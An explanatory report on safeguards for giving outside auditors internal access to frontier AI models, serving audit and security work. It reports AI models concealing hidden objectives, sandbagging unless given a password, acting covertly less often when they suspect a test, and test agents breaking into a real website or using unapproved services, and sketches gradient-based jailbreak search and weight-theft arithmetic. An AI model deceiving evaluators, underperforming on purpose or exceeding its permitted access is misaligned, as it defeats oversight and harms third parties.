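# Safeguards for giving outside auditors access to the internals of frontier AI models

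## What white-box access is and what it lets outsiders find

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, against a standard such as a law, an industry norm or the company's own claims about safety. Outside auditors can examine only what the company lets them see. Developers of frontier models, today's most capable general-purpose AI systems, keep most details of those models private. They have usually given outsiders little more than customers get, which is the ability to send the model text and read its reply. White-box access lets auditors inspect the model's inner workings and run experiments on them.

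Developers hesitate to grant white-box access because they fear theft, leaks and legal exposure. Safeguards meant to make it acceptable to them include secure rooms and controlled machines, vetting of auditors, logs of what auditors do, time limits, and contract terms on confidentiality and publication. Government testing institutes in the UK and the US have negotiated access to unreleased models, and in 2026 outside auditors worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Most safeguards also hinder the audit in some way. Whether access on these terms is worthwhile depends on how much auditors can learn from a model's internals that they can't learn from its outputs.

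### The parts of a model and the levels of access

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, passes them through a series of layers, and produces a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. The *weights* are the numbers that determine what each layer does. A large model has billions of them, and they stay fixed after training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. *Activations* are the intermediate values that the layers produce while processing a particular text, so they change with each input.

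A *gradient* measures how much a small change to each weight, or each part of the input, would raise or lower a result, such as the score of a forbidden answer. Developers use gradients to train models, and auditors can use them to search for inputs that make a model fail. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Auditors can compare checkpoints from before and after a repair to judge how well it worked.

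*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorted access into levels that later work has largely adopted.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it newly allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice and the model's outputs | Testing the model in situations that have not yet come up in use |
| Grey-box | Some internals as well, such as output probabilities or selected activations | Using the probabilities to guide a search for inputs that cause failures |
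| De facto white-box | Any computation on the internals, through an interface that does not release the weights | Attacks that use gradients, study of internal representations, fine-tuning (further training on a few examples) |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and architecture without restriction | Copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results, staff | Tracing a fault to the data or the decision that caused it |

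Outside-the-box access, such as access to training records, is separate from access to the model itself. An auditor can have either without the other.

The white-box row matters most for the design of safeguards. Every evaluation technique that Casper and colleagues list for full white-box access is also possible with de facto white-box access. Full access adds only the ability to take the model away, so a developer can in principle block copying without limiting which of these techniques an auditor can use. But nobody has yet built an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure, and Casper and colleagues call this an open area of research.

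Researchers do not all define the labels in the table the same way. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues place it at a higher level. A reader who sees "grey-box" in an audit report therefore cannot tell whether the auditors were able to fine-tune the model, which is what matters for some questions.

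### Why outputs alone fall short

A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. One bad output proves that a fault exists, but a model can pass every test and still have faults that appear only on inputs nobody thought of. Casper and colleagues point to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and backdoors (misbehaviour that only a hidden trigger sets off) as faults that ordinary test sets miss. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

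With gradients, an auditor can do much less guessing when searching for inputs that make a model fail. The auditor picks an output the model should never give, computes which changes to the input would make it more likely, applies the most promising change and repeats. This is harder with text than with images, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. Researchers therefore use gradients to shortlist word swaps, or alter the activations directly and observe the result. People developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which outsiders could only query, by using white-box methods on an open model and then transferring the attack.

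Internals can also supply evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery in them. An auditor with access to the model's activations can also train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics, which is stronger evidence against political flattery than even many innocuous replies.

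Safety training often suppresses a dangerous ability without removing it, and fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can bring it back. An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune the model can therefore check whether such abilities remain.

To test how often auditors with these methods catch faults that auditors without them would miss, researchers have planted faults and asked people to look for them.

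### Auditing games

The best-known of these games took place in 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, namely to exploit flaws in the way its training scored answers, and trained it further to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and the fourth could only query the model through an API, the channel by which outside software sends requests. Three of the four found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. The team that failed was the one with API access, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

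Advocates of deeper access often cite this result, but it comes from only one model and four teams. The successful teams also had the training data, which is outside-the-box access, so the game cannot show how much they would have found with the weights alone.

Auditors did worse in a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether they could detect models that hide their abilities during tests. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, meant to mislead the investigators. A blue team that could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations spent 160 person-hours and classified only one of the five models correctly.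 It missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three honest models.

With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team got two of five right. Training on a single correct worked example restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But honest models sometimes improved with training too, so a jump in the score did not prove concealment. The activation-based detectors did better than transcript reading, but they raised false alarms on the planted double negatives.

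The strongest counter-evidence comes from *AuditBench* itself. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, among them flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then tried to identify each model's behaviour, using ordinary chat and at most one extra tool at a time. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which was black-box. That tool had a helper model write many varied openings, which the target continued as raw text, outside its usual chat format. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with tougher training against confession.

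These figures depend on the investigator's ability as much as on the tools. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and it often had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. On models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, a white-box tool that breaks activations into readable features raised its successes from one in 16 runs to eight, while two black-box tools raised them to 15. Skilled people may get more out of internals than this agent did. Still, an auditor with a good querying set-up can go further than the 2025 game suggests, provided the developer offers an interface that accepts raw text, which an ordinary chat window does not.

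### Access weighed against data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho asked how much access is worth compared with other resources an auditor might negotiate for. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied three resources together: the number of the audited model's layers available to the probe, the number of queries, and the size of the probe, as a stand-in for computing power. Access started with the output, then added the raw scores or probabilities, then the hidden layers one by one, starting with those nearest the output.

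For the fairness task they trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that give a yes-or-no prediction, and had the probe estimate each one's fairness gap:

fairness gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

More queries cut the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the auditor can estimate it from outputs alone and mainly needs enough of them.

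The result was the opposite for manipulation detection, where a dishonest developer receives the auditor's query but reports the model's response to a different input. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. The raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05, plausibly because that layer still carries traces of the actual input.

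The lie-detection task used four real language models of 24 to 72 billion weights. The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a dataset that labels each reply as honest or a lie, and the probes trained on conversations in which an opening instruction told the model either to deceive or to answer truthfully. Almost all the benefit came from opening the hidden layer closest to the output, which raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less. More data could not fully make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. Without any hidden layer, 3,000 transcripts gave an AUROC of 0.90, while 100 transcripts with one layer gave 0.92 and 3,000 with one layer gave 0.98. Mistral's model was the exception, since access to deeper layers kept improving its results and more data could substitute for that access.

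These scores overstate how well the method would work in a real audit. When Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on kinds of lies they had not trained on, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind it fell to chance. A real auditor does not know in advance what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is closer to what such a probe would achieve today. The other two tasks used toy classifiers with five input features, so their exact numbers should not be applied to frontier models. But the wide variation in how much the internals help does carry over. Access to them made little difference for one question, while the auditor could not answer another without it.

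### Models that recognise tests

Many current models detect when a situation looks like a test, and some behave better when they do. This has made an old methodological argument urgent, because an auditor who sees only outputs cannot tell whether a model behaves well in general or only when it detects a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) makes the most direct case for giving auditors access to model internals. Apollo specialises in detecting deception by AI models and tests frontier models before release, so it would itself use the access it is asking for.

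Its main evidence is an experiment with OpenAI on the model o3. o3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the researchers edited that text. Deleting passages in which o3 speculated about being tested raised the share of runs in which it acted covertly from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the share from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor with ordinary query access cannot rewrite a model's reasoning partway through.

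Reading the reasoning is not enough either, since a model's activations can show signs of test recognition that its written reasoning does not mention. Apollo cites Anthropic's work on its Mythos Preview model, where tools that read the activations found such signs in 6.5% of cases, while the model's output mentioned being tested in 0.8%. When Anthropic dampened the internal signals associated with being tested, some forms of misbehaviour increased. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have these controls whenever the developer's own staff use them.

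Researchers still dispute how much test recognition distorts results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the findings as mixed. One group reported little causal effect in open models, while another reported that recognition inflates refusals of harmful requests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it what the test measured had a large effect, for better or worse depending on whether the description was correct.

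The newest models may be more sensitive to being told that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described as very tentative, that added one line to a prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment needed only black-box access. Prompting can show that a model reacts to being told about a test, but not how often it concludes that it is being tested without being told.

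In 43% of the automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.2), readouts from Anthropic's own white-box tools linked the model's recognition that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this recognition changed the model's behaviour. An outsider would need access to the internals to produce that estimate.

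### How much access a question needs

The case for requiring only limited access starts from the need to test the trained model itself. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, observe that the same training data or training method can produce many models that behave differently. Only the trained model therefore gives evidence about the system people will use, and black-box access is the weakest form of access to it. Cen and Alur hold that auditors should always have at least black-box access. They compare it to crash-testing a car, while an auditor with the weights could also inspect every component.

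Black-box access also has practical advantages. It doesn't directly expose trade secrets, it can be used before release, and the same test can run on many different systems without redesign. Each further level of access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the product, which risks helping a competitor or an attacker.

Google went further in 2021, when it maintained, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box access cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and they expect auditors to need supplements such as output probabilities. They also argued that staff can misreport to an auditor how they make decisions, whereas a black-box audit of an AI system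 is sure to be faithful to its behaviour in practice. Models that recognise tests greatly weaken that contrast, as does the dishonest developer in the manipulation task, which Cen helped to design two years later.

The evidence favours matching access to the question the auditor is trying to answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends access in proportion to the scope of the audit and the confidence it is meant to give. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for a minor update and white-box access for a model that is much more capable than earlier ones. An auditor measuring a fairness gap needs a large query allowance. Activations from a layer near the output may be enough to detect lies. Searching for suppressed abilities requires permission to fine-tune the model, and tracing a fault to its origin requires the training records.

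None of these tasks requires the auditor to take a copy of the weights. Even Apollo's list doesn't include one. It covers raw reasoning text, activations, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safety restrictions, and ways to make the model less likely to recognize that it is being tested, with the sensitive work done in isolated environments. For many audits, then, the developer has to protect a stream of activations or a retrained copy on its own servers. This is a smaller problem than handing over the model, but not a trivial one, because activations and gradients can reveal parts of the weights.

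## What developers risk when outsiders see model internals

A developer that gives auditors access to a model's internals risks several kinds of loss, and a safeguard against one may not protect against another. For example, a locked-down computer can stop an auditor from copying the weights, but not from remembering how the developer trained the model. The table lists the main losses and the safeguards that most directly address each.

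| Loss | How it could happen in an audit | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | An intruder uses an auditor's login to download the model | Keeping the weights on the developer's machines and limiting outgoing data |
| Leaked training methods and other trade secrets | An auditor reads a training document and later joins a competitor | Vetting, limits on later jobs, confidentiality agreements |
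| Exposure of users' data | An auditor reads records of real conversations | Removing personal details, or allowing the records to be read only on site |
| Things seen by accident | An auditor overhears talk about an unrelated product | Separate rooms and narrow permissions |
| Legal or reputational trouble | A finding contradicts the company's public claims | Agreed rules on publication and on demands from courts |
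| Staff time and delayed releases | Engineers set up accounts and answer questions | Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person |

### How the losses differ

RAND, an American research organisation that works on security policy, described model weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* as the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work. The weights are the product of the company's spending on data, research and computing power. A thief with enough hardware can run the model immediately and train away its safety restrictions, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

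A stolen training method is less useful at first than a stolen working model, but may be worth more in the long run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Such knowledge has little direct use for anyone without the computers, data and engineers to apply it, but a well-equipped competitor can apply it to every later model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Some techniques keep their value for years, while others lose it within weeks because somebody else finds them.

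An audit can expose users' data when auditors need records of real use, for instance to check whether a company's monitoring catches misbehaviour. These records can contain anything users typed. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list differential privacy among the possible protections. It adds random noise to an audit's results so that nobody can trace them to an individual. This works for totals and averages, but doesn't help when auditors have to read the conversations.

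Auditors who work in a developer's offices may also learn things by chance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that auditors may overhear conversations, notice systems outside the agreed scope, or hear informally from staff about worries not raised with management. The developer can seat auditors away from unrelated work, but they are then less likely to hear an unplanned remark from an engineer, which may be the best lead they get.

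Accurate findings can harm the developer. An auditor might discover that a monitoring system the company had publicly vouched for missed unauthorised activity by AI agents. Courts can also demand an auditor's work. A US federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as audits are voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them.

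Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers will have to bear much of the legal and reputational risk, because audits are meant to expose the problems that create it. That seems right. One option they mention, a clause that lets the developer withdraw before publication, would remove most of the risk but also most of the reason for outsiders to trust the audit.

A more ordinary problem is that audits take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff. Auditors need background checks, company computers, supervised rooms and sometimes escorts, though much of this resembles the routine for a new employee. An audit before release can also delay a launch, but so can the incidents that audits are meant to prevent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal tests. OpenAI temporarily slowed its model development afterwards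 and reported great cost and delays to its research.

Permission to change the model also creates a risk of tampering. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated how much each type of access adds to each type of security risk. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. They judged write access to a model's internals the riskiest overall, because someone who can alter the weights could remove safety training or plant a backdoor. An auditor who fine-tunes a separate copy can't affect what customers use in this way unless that copy replaces the product.

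Read access was rated high risk for both theft and accidental exposure. Ordinary querying was still rated medium risk for theft, because a competitor can train an imitation on a model's answers (known as distillation). Developers therefore already carry some risk of theft when they sell access to customers. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues describe as indicative.

### Grading attackers and accidents

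The strength a safeguard needs depends on who might try to get past it. RAND's 2024 report graded attacks by operational capacity (OC), roughly the people, time and money behind them.

| Grade | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
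| OC3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has far less but starts with access |
| OC4 | State-sponsored group or intelligence agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| OC5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Tlaie and Farrell applied these grades to audits that outsiders conduct remotely. They added a second scale, from I1 to I5, for how far a threat depends on someone wanting to cause it. Three of their examples show the range:

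- A foreign government breaks into the auditor's systems to steal the weights or manipulate the evaluation (OC5, I5).
- A careless evaluator stores login details in an unprotected place, where outsiders can find them (OC3, I2).
- An aggrieved contractor sabotages the audit or leaks confidential information (OC1, I5).

The intent scale is useful because it separates threats that call for different responses. Contractual penalties may deter the contractor, but they do little to prevent forgetfulness. Logins that expire quickly work better against forgetfulness, because a lost login soon stops working. A foreign intelligence service has signed no contract, so only technical and physical defences can stop it.

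The capacity scores are less convincing. Tlaie and Farrell follow RAND in placing insiders at OC3, but score the contractor at OC1. RAND's grading makes more sense, because someone who already has a login is past the defences that would stop a hobbyist. The map also does not show how likely each threat is.

RAND's framework pairs each grade of attacker with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should be able to stop it. The 2024 report identified 38 ways of attacking model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the report. The 2026 extension by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers 44 ways of obtaining training methods and similar knowledge. Six are new, including drawing information out of people in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

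Work on the highest security level has moved from describing it towards setting a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), first published in May, aims for defences that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers.

Informal estimates place today's developers well below that. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. A 2026 blog post, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly SL3. If these estimates are right, a determined state may be able to steal the weights directly from the developer. To avoid increasing the risk of theft, an auditor then needs to be at least as hard to break into as the developer, but does not need SL5 defences.

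### Weights are large and ideas are small

A simple calculation shows why limits on outgoing data can protect weights. Take a model with one trillion parameters, as engineers also call the weights, and suppose that each takes up one byte:

1 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte = 8 trillion bits

8 trillion bits ÷ 100 million bits per second = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in about 22 hours. If the developer let only one gigabyte leave the system each day, the same theft would take 1,000 days. By then the model would probably be obsolete, and the security team would have had almost three years to notice. Tlaie and Farrell recommend limiting bandwidth because it makes large thefts slower and easier to detect.

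The cap has to cover the whole system. If ten stolen accounts each had their own daily gigabyte, the theft would take 100 days. A thief might also compress the weights to half a byte each, which would halve that time at some loss of quality. The cap does little to prevent distillation, because a gigabyte of plain text holds well over 100 million words. Limits on the number of queries are more useful for that.

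Training methods are easier to leak. A ten-page training recipe might take up 30 kilobytes, or 0.003% of the daily gigabyte, and the open connection would carry it in less than three thousandths of a second. An auditor who understands the subject could also memorise the main points and write them down at home, without sending anything.

Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in a conversation. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that the attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The study's twenty experts consistently treated human sources, from bribed employees to careless talk at conferences, as the most serious threat. Technical controls can still help by keeping sensitive documents in few places and showing each person only what they need. Beyond that, a developer has to rely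 on the people it lets in and on trade secret law.

In an audit, outside-the-box access to training records may be harder to protect than white-box access to the model, even though developers tend to see the model's internals as the most sensitive thing they could open up. An auditor can run many experiments on activations through a controlled machine without learning the training recipe. But an auditor who traces a fault to its origin has to read about the training itself, and will still know what they read after the access ends.

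### The Irregular incident

In July 2026, an outside evaluation caused harm unrelated to stolen secrets. Irregular, which also tests AI models for their developers, was running exercises in which OpenAI models had to hack into a simulated system and find hidden information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected. One target's invented name happened to match a real website's address, and a model broke into that site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

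Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, paused the evaluations and added safeguards. The affected parties also received notice. OpenAI (2026) published an account on 4 August, while Irregular was still investigating. By then, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data and had reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment.

A separate case at the UK AI Security Institute came to light at about the same time. The institute had deliberately given AI agents internet access so they could download tools, and some agents used real outside services in ways it had not approved. It identified 19 such events, two of which involved an OpenAI model. Its monitoring detected the activity three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

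The incident at Irregular harmed a third party with no role in the audit, a kind of harm that lists of risks to the developer easily leave out. It also has no obvious place in the threat map, since the model itself took the harmful action and no outside attacker was involved. The company's expertise in protecting weights did not prevent an ordinary configuration error. The incident is weak evidence against white-box access in particular, because it required only the ability to run a capable model with reduced safeguards. Auditors need that for many tests of dangerous capabilities, whether or not they can see the internals.

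OpenAI responded in August by announcing a review, but did not yet set final requirements for evaluators. The company planned to examine how it identifies high-risk evaluations and how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It also planned to review what it expects of evaluators on isolation, login details, monitoring, when to stop a test and how to report incidents.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes seven principles that OpenAI published in September. They would give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced protocols for assessors who work inside the company. These cover matters such as a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

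### Risks that developers already accept

Most of these dangers exist even without auditors. Employees know the training methods and can take that knowledge to a new job. Hurel and colleagues recount that in 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. They also cite an Anthropic contractor that left a folder open to the public containing guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access.

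Suppliers create similar risks. A developer that rents computers from a cloud provider stores its weights on machines that another company runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list vendors with access to information, and the services and equipment an organisation uses, among the routes attackers can take.

The closest precedent for a leak through outside researchers is Meta's release of its LLaMA model. Meta distributed the model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. This is a reason to control copies strictly, but it is weak evidence about the risk from auditors who use a model on the developer's servers and never receive the weights.

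Developers also make errors in test environments. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's internal testing. Charnock and colleagues also cite three incidents in which misconfigured test environments let Anthropic's models gain unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Auditors still add some risk, because each extra person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely and each extra login gives an intruder another way in. But an audit can involve very few people. For its first assessment inside Anthropic in 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, used one staff member for three weeks. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions on later employment, an auditor could in some respects pose less risk to trade secrets than the developer's own staff, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

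Auditors differ from employees in three important ways. A remote auditor may connect from a network the developer does not control. An auditor may also work for several competing developers, so one mistake can affect all of them, as the related incidents in Irregular's test environment show. And an auditor's job may include telling the public what went wrong. Developers therefore have good reason to require secure machines and to limit which secrets an auditor can take to a competitor, but not to keep embarrassing findings out of a report.

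## Secure rooms on the developer's premises and controlled remote access

A developer can let outside auditors study a model while keeping the weights on its own machines. The auditors can work in a locked room on the developer's premises, or they can send experiments through a remote interface that runs their code alongside the model. A locked room suits open-ended work because auditors can decide what to examine next as they go. A remote interface saves travel and supervision, but its designers have to decide beforehand what it will allow.

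### Inside a secure room

AI developers have no common standard for secure rooms. The closest working example is the room where experts in a lawsuit read another company's source code, and a room for AI audits would use much the same procedures.

Auditors arrive at an agreed time, and staff check their identity against a list of approved people. If the login works only on machines in the secure room, someone who steals the password cannot use it elsewhere. However, auditors have to travel and can work only while the room is open. Software Litigation Consulting, which covers source-code review from the expert's side, lists access from nine to six on weekdays among the restrictions experts face. It objects that these hours interfere with "2AM brainstorms". Large computations may run for days, so the developer has to let jobs continue after the room closes.

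Auditors leave phones, laptops and storage devices outside the secure room. Even if the software blocks copying, a phone camera can photograph anything on a screen, such as a page of a training recipe. The rule also prevents auditors from sending a puzzling chart to a specialist colleague, so either the small team in the room needs all the necessary expertise or the developer has to approve outside advisers in advance.

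The auditors then use a computer that belongs to the developer and has no internet connection. This blocks uploads and prevents accidents, such as an expert typing a secret into a search engine. Source code fits on a single isolated computer, but a frontier model runs on racks of specialised chips. The computer in the room therefore needs an internal link to the developer's data centre, and the developer has to isolate that whole route from the internet. The configuration error at Irregular in July 2026 showed that an environment can be online when everyone believes it is isolated.

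Auditors working on an offline computer can use only the software installed on it. If developers screen each program first, they reduce the risk that it carries malicious code into their network, but an auditor who finds a program missing partway through the audit may lose a day waiting for it. Using only the developer's own tools avoids this delay, but then any fault in those tools carries over into the audit. Auditors also cannot reach another company's model from the room, so those who rely on AI agents may have only the model they are auditing to assist them.

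The developer also decides how many chips the auditors can use. Searching for inputs that make a model fail takes many runs, and fine-tuning takes more memory than ordinary use. Auditors allowed to inspect every activation can still achieve little with a tiny share of the computing power.

A supervisor may watch the auditors in person or by camera, while software logs record what happens on the computer. Supervision can catch someone copying a screen by hand. It also lets the developer see which tests the auditors are planning, and staff could then prepare the model for those tests.

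At the end, a reviewer checks the auditors' notes and files for weights, training methods and users' data before any of this material leaves, but cannot check what the auditors remember. Review takes time, and a reviewer who works for the developer may be tempted to hold back a result because it is embarrassing. The rules therefore have to define what counts as secret and name someone to settle disagreements.

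### Source-code review in US patent cases

In US patent cases, a company often has to show its source code, the human-readable text of its programs, to experts working for its opponent. The opponent may be a direct competitor. A court-approved protective order generally sets the conditions, though a private confidentiality agreement could also do so, according to DisputeSoft's *Source Code Protective Orders, From the Perspective of a Source Code Examiner*.

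A widely relevant template is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*, since that court's district includes Silicon Valley. Its optional terms for source code include the following:

- The owner offers the code for inspection "on a secured computer in a secured room without Internet access". The computer has no network link to others, and the experts must be able to search the code.
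- Inspection takes place during normal business hours or at other times that both sides accept.
- The experts may not copy any code onto a storage device.
- The owner may watch them, but "only to ensure that there is no unauthorized recording, copying, or transmission".
- The experts may request paper copies of "limited portions" that they reasonably need for court papers, expert reports or testimony. They may not use printing as a substitute for reading the code on the computer.
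- The experts' side records who has inspected the code, locks up the printouts and may not scan them.

The limit on monitoring experts would be worth copying in AI audits because it lets a supervisor look for theft without giving the company a right to study the experts' strategy.

Printing causes disputes because experts need extracts to prove a point, while the owner fears losing the whole program page by page. Under the California template, the owner can challenge a request for paper copies, and the requesting side must then justify the amount. In *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc* (2013), as summarised by eDiscovery Law, the court kept this rule and refused to let the experts make electronic copies. It also approved a ban on mobile phones and other recording devices, and Apple promised to provide a landline. The experts had to take their notes on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied.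 This makes it harder to carry code out in a notebook, but the experts need assurance that the computer's owner will not read their notes.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Default Standard for Access to Source Code* addresses that worry by having an independent escrow agent, who holds property on behalf of two parties, keep the computer. The two sides share the cost. Once inspection begins, nobody from the owner's side may use the computer again. The Delaware terms are stricter in other respects, admitting only two outside lawyers and two experts and forbidding printing or copying without the owner's agreement.

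A neutral site would keep an AI developer from watching the tests. It would also require the developer to send the weights to another organisation's machines, which would need protection as strong as the developer's own.

Even companies that accept source-code inspection in principle argue over the details. In *Philips North America LLC et al v. Global Medical Imaging, LLC*, both sides wanted a protective order but asked the court to settle how inspections should work. In *Belville et al v. Ford Motor Company*, the court told the parties to negotiate a special order for Ford's electronic throttle-control code. Ford said that different versions of the code existed for each model line, and possibly for each type of vehicle. An AI developer may likewise have many checkpoints and variants of one model, so access terms have to specify which ones auditors can examine.

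Software Litigation Consulting's *Source Code & Software Patents*, a guide for lawyers and experts, suggests that some strict orders are retaliation for the other side's excessive demands. It also warns that lawyers frequently accept restrictions without understanding how they will affect the examination. The people who will run the tests should therefore help negotiate the access terms. A lawyer may not notice that a ban on new software makes a planned experiment impossible.

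Patent litigation shows that companies can let an opponent's experts examine some of their most valuable secrets under enforceable rules. AI audits differ in three ways that weaken the comparison. First, an expert can learn a great deal by reading source code, but has to run computations to learn much from a model's weights. Second, a patent expert usually looks for a particular feature, while an AI auditor may be looking for faults that nobody has described. Third, litigants can take a dispute to a judge, but in a voluntary AI audit the developer makes the final decision unless the contract gives that power to someone else. Casper and colleagues see a need for a process in which developers can object to particular requests and someone rules on the objections.

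Governments impose stricter controls on rooms for classified material. US officials read the most sensitive intelligence in sensitive compartmented information facilities, which the government accredits for physical security and protection against eavesdropping. Visitors need a security clearance and leave their phones outside. An AI developer could build a room to that standard, but it cannot issue clearances or make leaking a national security crime. Requiring government clearance would also exclude many capable auditors, especially foreign ones.

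### Sending the experiment to the model

With remote access, auditors stay in their own offices and send instructions to the developer's servers. Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) explores this as a way to give researchers the minimum access they need while limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. The difficulty is working out that minimum before the research begins.

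Researchers already use such a system on open models, whose weights anyone can download. It combines NNsight, software for writing experiments on a model's internals, with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs those experiments on shared computers (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, *NNsight and NDIF*, 2024).

The researcher writes ordinary Python code that names points inside the model to read or change. NNsight turns this code into an *intervention graph*, a description of the operations and how they connect, and sends it to NDIF instead of running the code immediately. NDIF's servers, which already have the model in memory, run the researcher's operations between the model's own and return only the values the researcher marked for saving.

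In one published example, a researcher changes the activations inside a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and sees the effect without downloading the model. The prompt is "The truth is the", and three lines of code set three neurons, or individual activation values, in one layer to 10. The model then produces a word such as "lie" where it would have produced "truth".

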